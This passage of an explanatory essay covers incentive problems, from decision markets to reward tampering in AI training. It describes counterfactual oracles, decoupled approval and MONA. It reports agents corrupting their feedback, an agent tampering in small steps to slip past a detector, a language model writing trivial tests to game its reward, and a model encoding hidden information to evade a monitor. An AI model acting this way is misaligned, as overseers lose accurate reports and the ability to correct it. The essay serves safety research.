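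If the adviser honestly reports a 0.6 chance of success for X and 0.1 for Y, the decision maker takes X, and the expected squared error is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If the adviser instead reports 0.05 for X, the decision maker takes Y, and the expected squared error is 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09. The lie improves the adviser's score but cuts the chance of success from 60% to 10%. The adviser's record also looks perfectly calibrated, because Y succeeds as often as the adviser said it would and nobody tests the false figure for X.

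This is a flaw in *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. Traders forecast the result of each option, the decision maker acts on the final forecasts, and the organiser cancels all trades on the options not taken. In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) credit Othman and Sandholm (2010) with showing that this arrangement can reward lying.

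In a market, a trader can also profit from a different kind of lie, because traders earn money for improving on the previous forecast. Chen and colleagues imagine a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's true chance is only 1/3. If the trader only corrects the solar forecast, the company picks wind and cancels the solar trades, so the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, the worse investment, and pays the trader for correcting the solar forecast.

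### Dividing the score by the chance of being chosen

Chen and colleagues repair the incentive by giving every option some chance of being chosen and dividing the adviser's score by that chance. Suppose the decision maker takes the option with the higher report 95% of the time and the other option 5% of the time:

| Scoring of the adviser | Honest report | Reporting X as 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the better-looking option is ever taken | 0.24 | 0.09 |
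| Random choice, ordinary score | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Random choice, score divided by the chance | 0.33 | 0.63 |

These are expected errors, so the adviser prefers the lower number in each row. Random choice alone doesn't remove the incentive to lie, because the decision maker seldom tests X after the false report. Dividing the error on the tested option by the chance of choosing that option corrects for this. The expected penalty is then the sum of the errors on both options, whichever one the decision maker favours, and the adviser can reduce it only by being accurate about both.

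The 5% can be smaller, but it can't be zero in a market. Chen and colleagues prove this by comparing two experts who disagree only about an option the decision maker will never take. Both experts expect the same score from any given report, so no scoring rule can give each of them a reason to report their own belief. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who can mark only one question per exam. Students will study every topic equally only if the assistant might mark any question and gives more weight to the questions that were less likely to be marked.

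This fix has several drawbacks. In the example, the success rate falls from 60% to 57.5%, because the decision maker must sometimes take an option that everyone expects to fail. The promise to do so is also hard to keep once the reports are in, and an adviser who doubts it has less reason to be honest. If the option is a dangerous drug or a reckless investment, the decision maker shouldn't keep the promise.

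The scores also vary widely. Even an honest adviser has a 0.5% chance of receiving a penalty of 0.81/0.05 = 16.2, compared with an average of 0.33, because the decision maker may try Y and it may succeed. Reducing the chance of taking Y makes such penalties rarer but larger. A market organiser's payouts vary in a similar way, and *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes an insurance mechanism that passes this risk to a third party.

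In *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2022) used the same scores to train several software agents in simulations. Each agent held part of the information needed for a decision. For a learning program, a rare penalty 50 times the average is a source of noise, much like the heavily weighted results in the factory's log.

### Paying for results instead of accuracy

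A decision maker who wants good advice more than a full set of forecasts can give the adviser a share of the result. If the adviser earns $100 for a success and nothing for a failure, recommending X earns it $60 on average and recommending Y earns it $10. The decision maker can then follow the advice every time, without making any choices at random.

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that when the decision maker always follows the recommendation, such a payment can also give the adviser a strict incentive to report the recommended option's expected value to the decision maker, but no other fact about its results. Suppose a safe project earns exactly $50,000, while a risky one earns either nothing or $120,000 with equal probability. The risky project is worth $10,000 more on average, but a bonus for predicting the exact profit would give the adviser a reason to recommend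 the safe one.

The decision maker can learn the expected value by selling shares at rising prices. Suppose 99 shares are priced at 1 cent, 2 cents and so on up to 99 cents, and each pays $1 if the recommended option succeeds. An adviser who recommends X should keep buying until the price reaches 60 cents, which reveals the 60% chance and gives an expected profit of $17.70. Recommending Y would give an expected profit of only 45 cents. Exaggerating X's chance by buying shares up to 90 cents would reduce the expected profit to $13.05.

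Oesterheld and Conitzer find that if a payment scheme for several advisers is to work whatever the advisers know, it must not let any of them profit from failure. This rules out the bets against an outcome that ordinary prediction markets allow, since an adviser holding such a bet would gain from recommending a bad option. The scheme also can't pay advisers according to how much their information changes the decision, so it may pay someone whose information turns out to be useless.

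The payment also has to be tied to the right result. If the factory pays its adviser $1 for each serviced machine that succeeds, the adviser earns $98 by recommending healthy machines and $80 by recommending worn ones. If it pays $1 for every fault-free machine in the building, the adviser earns $148 by recommending healthy machines and $178 by recommending worn ones. The owners can create this incentive to recommend worn machines without knowing what would have happened otherwise, but they would still need an experiment to find out how much of the $178 the advice caused.

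### Wrong measurements

Randomisation shows how the advice affected outcomes only as the feedback channel records them. Suppose the program's reassuring notices stop operators from logging short stoppages, so that the recorded success rate for serviced worn machines is 90% instead of 80%. The estimated gain from servicing will then be 40 percentage points instead of 30. Collecting more data would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

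Weighting can magnify the effect of tampering. If someone changes ten of the 25 successes among unserviced worn machines to faults, the estimated success rate without servicing falls from 50% to 30%, and the apparent gain from servicing rises to 50 percentage points. Changing ten entries among the 950 serviced worn machines would move their rate by only about one point. The records from withheld cases therefore need the most protection.

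The payment schemes don't solve this problem either. Chen and colleagues assume that experts can affect the outcome only through their advice, which excludes an adviser that can influence the operators or edit the log. If such an adviser holds a share in reported success, it earns as much when a fault goes unrecorded as when no fault happens.

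## Removing the incentive to influence the score

The factory's owners could lock the log to stop an adviser from editing it. But in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) doubt that locks and encryption will hold against increasingly capable systems. They look instead for ways to design systems that gain nothing by tampering.

### Paths from action to reward

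Their tool is the *causal influence diagram*, in which arrows connect a system's actions, the events they affect and the reward. The factory's program has a path that its owners want:

choice of machines → condition of the machines → recorded faults → reward.

If it can also change the level of vibration that counts as a fault, it has a second path:

change to the threshold → recorded faults → reward.

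Here, a system has an "incentive" to influence something if doing so would raise its reward. This is possible only if that thing lies on a path from the system's action to its reward, however capable the system is. Even when a path exists, there may be nothing to gain. For example, if the threshold for a fault is already so high that nothing counts as one, raising it further doesn't increase the reward.

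Changing the threshold is tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns readings into a score. If the owners revise that rule using operators' reports, the program could tamper with the feedback by wording its notices so that operators ask for a more lenient rule. It could also tamper with the rule's inputs, perhaps by recommending that mechanics move the vibration sensors to a quieter part of each machine.

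### Scoring plans by today's rule

One protection for the rule is *current-reward optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Schmidhuber's work on the Gödel machine. The system predicts what would happen under each plan, then scores the prediction with the rule in force today, even if the plan would change the rule. With the invented factory's numbers:

| Plan | Fault-free machines | Score under the later rule | Score under today's rule |
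|---|---|---|---|
| Service the worn machines | 178 | 178 | 178 |
| Service nothing and stop counting faults | 148 | 200 | 148 |

An ordinary planner chooses the second plan, and one that uses today's rule chooses the first.

This protection can make a bad rule harder to correct. Everitt and colleagues describe a simulated agent that pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its user wants diamonds, but the initial rule mistakenly rewards rocks, and the agent receives a correction if it passes the user. If the agent considers how a new rule would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though the current rule will govern all its future choices, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. The second design is easier to correct but does less to protect a good rule from accidental changes.

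Neither version prevents tampering with inputs, because today's rule would also give a perfect score to readings from badly placed sensors. To address this, Everitt and colleagues discuss scoring the system's own estimate of the machines' condition rather than the sensor readings. A program that accounts for having moved a sensor can still estimate that a bearing is worn. But the designers must be able to interpret that estimate, which is difficult if it consists of the internal activity of a neural network.

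These results come from diagrams and small examples, and they depend on assumptions such as the rule having no direct effect on the outside world. They also cover only tampering. If today's rule counts successes only among serviced machines, a program that follows it without tampering will still service the healthy ones.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, remove a different path, the one that runs through the people who read a forecast. Their *counterfactual oracle* is a question-answering system that works as follows:

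1. The system answers a question about something measurable, such as a company's profit.
2. A random draw occasionally hides the answer from everyone. This is an "erasure".
3. After an erasure, an automatic process waits for the result and scores the answer.
4. If there is no erasure, the system receives a reward of zero, and only then do people see the answer.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S scores the answer o against the result F. With a suitable scoring rule, such as squared error, the best answer is the expected result given that nobody reads the answer. Persuading or frightening readers can't improve the score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) represents this as two copies of the world and attaches the reward only to the copy where nobody reads the answer.

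To illustrate the design, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would otherwise make 6, the network learns to predict 6, and publishing this raises the profit to 7.8. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. Repeatedly retraining on published results would instead lead to a prediction of 10.5, which is accurate only because publishing it raises the profit to 10.5.

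People often need to know what would happen if no forecast were made. In the hypothetical hospital, patients with the warning sign have a 60% risk of death under ordinary care. A counterfactual oracle would keep predicting 60% no matter how many lives its warnings saved, because the rescued patients would never enter its training data.

The drawback is that the hospital must withhold some warnings. If it withholds one in 100, 10,000 warnings produce 100 scored cases, and those 100 patients go without a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which answers are erased only in the model the system uses for planning. This avoids withholding real answers but relies on the model to predict what would happen without them.

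The design is also better suited to forecasts than to advice. Nobody can follow a hidden recommendation, so the outcome can't show whether following it would have helped. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that an oracle can usefully answer "will this treatment work?" only if doctors test the treatment after an erasure. And if staff respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first may predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer.

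### Rating one action and taking another

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to train a system on a supervisor's ratings while separating those ratings from the action it has just taken. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from its current policy. It carries out the first, and the supervisor rates the second, taking its long-term consequences into account. The update then changes the probability of the rated action only.

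Suppose a program either works, which deserves a rating of 1, or tampers, which deserves 0 but adds 10 points to whatever rating the log records at that step. It currently does each half the time:

| Action rated | Recorded rating if it is also the action taken | Average recorded rating if drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 6 |
| Tampering | 10 | 5 |

With separate draws, half of the ratings for work get the extra 10 points, and so do half of those for tampering. The extra points cancel out, leaving work ahead by the true difference of one point. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average policy-gradient update is then the same as with honest ratings, provided that tampering adds the same amount to every rating.

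The experiment used a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. The distance between two blocks represented the agent's feedback, so the agent could corrupt the feedback by moving the blocks.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average return from the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
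| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the agent can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so 6% is probably about the rate of accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement came before decoupling, when the agent stopped planning for future rewards and learned from approval of each action. The size of that improvement is uncertain because the first row used a different learning algorithm from the two approval rows. With an algorithm closer to the first row's, tampering was 26% under ordinary approval and 12% under decoupled approval.

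The detector caught every case of tampering by an agent that hadn't trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Uesato and colleagues suggest that developers can use a detector to decide whether to deploy a system, instead of using it in training.

The ratings in this experiment came from a network trained on the true reward, and training took roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions without seeing their results.

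The main theoretical objection is that some actions raise only their own ratings. A persuasive notice might convince a supervisor that persuasive notices are good, without improving the supervisor's opinion of anything else. In the example above, if only tampering receives the extra 10 points, its average rating is 10 times the share of steps on which the program tampers. Tampering then looks better than work once the program tampers on more than 10% of steps. Below that rate, the update still favours work, and Uesato and colleagues suspect that their method may remain safe when such actions are rare.

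### Training one step at a time

A system can also prepare several steps ahead to influence its score. *Context swapping* removed the incentive to do this by giving the later benefit to another learner. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) leaves the later benefit out of the training reward for earlier steps.

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its immediate reward and the rewards that follow. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, replaces the later rewards with an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be:

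training reward = immediate reward + overseer's forecast.

Suppose the factory's program can recommend training the mechanics or moving the sensors to where they miss faults. Either one lowers the recorded score by 1 point this month and raises it by 5 next month, so ordinary reinforcement learning gives both a total of 4. Under MONA, the overseer forecasts a benefit of 5 from training the mechanics and none from moving the sensors, so training gets a total of 4 and moving the sensors gets −1. Moving the sensors gets the lower total even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as a trick, as long as the overseer sees no benefit in it.

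Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another model checked whether the tests were correct but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing the same trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and wrote code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA learner received the same rewards, but the code's score didn't affect how it learned to write tests. Its recorded score was lower than the ordinary learner's, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The pattern held across ten runs of each method.

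In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. In the artificial data, cash flow predicted the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality every time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the highest average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. MONA scored about that. The ordinary learner scored higher by describing English applicants more negatively than Welsh ones, and its score dropped sharply when the researchers switched the nationalities.

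Farquhar and colleagues' experiment is better evidence of hidden communication between steps than of a response to monitoring, though they describe the ordinary learner's behaviour as evading the monitor. The monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but its penalties stayed below 0.002 out of 1 for both learners. When they once accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead, the learner still hid the information in its tone. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality.

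The third setting was a small grid where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it sees a box go in, but an agent that blocks the camera can push in two boxes and score for both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that, in the published data from neural-network training, 91.5% of attempts exploited the camera after ordinary learning and none did after MONA. Agents trained with MONA did what the designers intended 99.9% of the time. When training began with an agent that always exploited the camera, MONA also removed that behaviour.

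### Where the approval comes from

In the main grid experiments, the overseer's forecasts came from a perfect solution to the intended task. Adding noise to these forecasts made the one-step learner less reliable. Letting it plan further ahead restored performance, but when it planned too far ahead, it used the camera trick again.

Basing approval on observed results can also undo the protection. In one version of the loan experiment, a second copy of the model, which no longer learned, made a decision from each summary. The result of that decision served as the approval for the summary. The first model soon learned to use its tone to steer the second. An overseer who waits to see how a plan turned out before approving it could create the same incentive.

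Heath replaced the perfect forecasts in the grid with learned ones. The best version never exploited the camera, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it may have avoided cheating because it had learned very little. Heath's learned overseer was also trained to recognise the camera trick and mark it down, whereas MONA is meant to work even when nobody can recognise the trick. This small follow-up does not show whether MONA works with a realistic overseer.

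### Outcomes or approval

Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA may sacrifice good strategies. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and understood only later that it was brilliant, so an overseer would have had no reason to approve it in advance.

This doesn't limit MONA to what its overseers could do themselves, because people can often recognise a good plan that they couldn't have produced. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if approval accurately predicts how well an expert would do after each action, a perfectly trained MONA system does at least as well as the expert. But the system has no incentive to learn a strategy whose value the overseer can't see.

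An invented set of proposals shows how each kind of training can go wrong:

| Proposal | Real gain | Recorded outcome | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Surprisingly good | 14 | 14 | 6 |
| Corrupts the record | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Sounds persuasive | 3 | 3 | 12 |

If only the first two proposals are available, outcome training chooses the better one, but approval training does not. Adding the third makes outcome training choose the worst of the three. If a proposal like the third exists in a share g of tasks, outcome training gains 14 − 12g on average, which exceeds approval training's constant 10 only when g is below one third. Adding the persuasive proposal makes approval training fail too. If the overseer is fooled by such a proposal in half of all tasks, approval training gains only 6.5 on average, and outcome training gains more as long as the record can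 be corrupted in fewer than 62.5% of tasks.

Outcomes are the better guide when the system can hardly influence the record and the record measures what people want. A win at Go meets both conditions, and a completed Lyft ride comes fairly close. The case for using outcomes is even stronger if the best strategies are likely to surprise experts and mistakes are easy to reverse.

Approval is more useful when a knowledgeable person can judge a step before its results arrive and a hidden failure would be harmful. For example, an edit that hides an error message may stay in a programmer's code for months, but a reviewer could reject it immediately. The step must also be small enough to check, because a reviewer who can assess one edit may not be able to assess a month of an agent's work.

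Under MONA, a system still has an incentive to win approval dishonestly within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it can gain by misleading the overseer, and that MONA can't prevent flattery in individual replies. In their coding experiment, a model could also cheat in one step by writing code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Replacing the overseer with a reward model creates more such opportunities. Meta's twelfth character model, for example, scored well on learned preferences but engaged users less.

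Information about outcomes may help reduce flattery. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang, Hu and others to show raters a simulation of what happens after someone follows an answer. In the earlier booking experiment, a simulation of the user arriving at the airport without a ticket would have exposed the false confirmation. Farquhar and colleagues consider it safer, because of their loan experiment, to keep outcomes out of the ratings and use other methods against single-step deception. The two proposals address different failures, so a system that both flatters its users and plans ahead would need protection against both.

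Removing an incentive from one stage of training also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. Farquhar and colleagues cite Richard Ngo's 2020 objection that a model trained with short-sighted updates may still learn to pursue goals over many steps. A model could carry over from earlier training a habit of seeking high scores, as Anthropic's experiment with hackable tasks suggests.

In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers of current systems to improve their monitoring before resorting to MONA. In 2026, METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated extensively. This makes it more urgent to test MONA on stronger models, although monitoring did catch the cheating.
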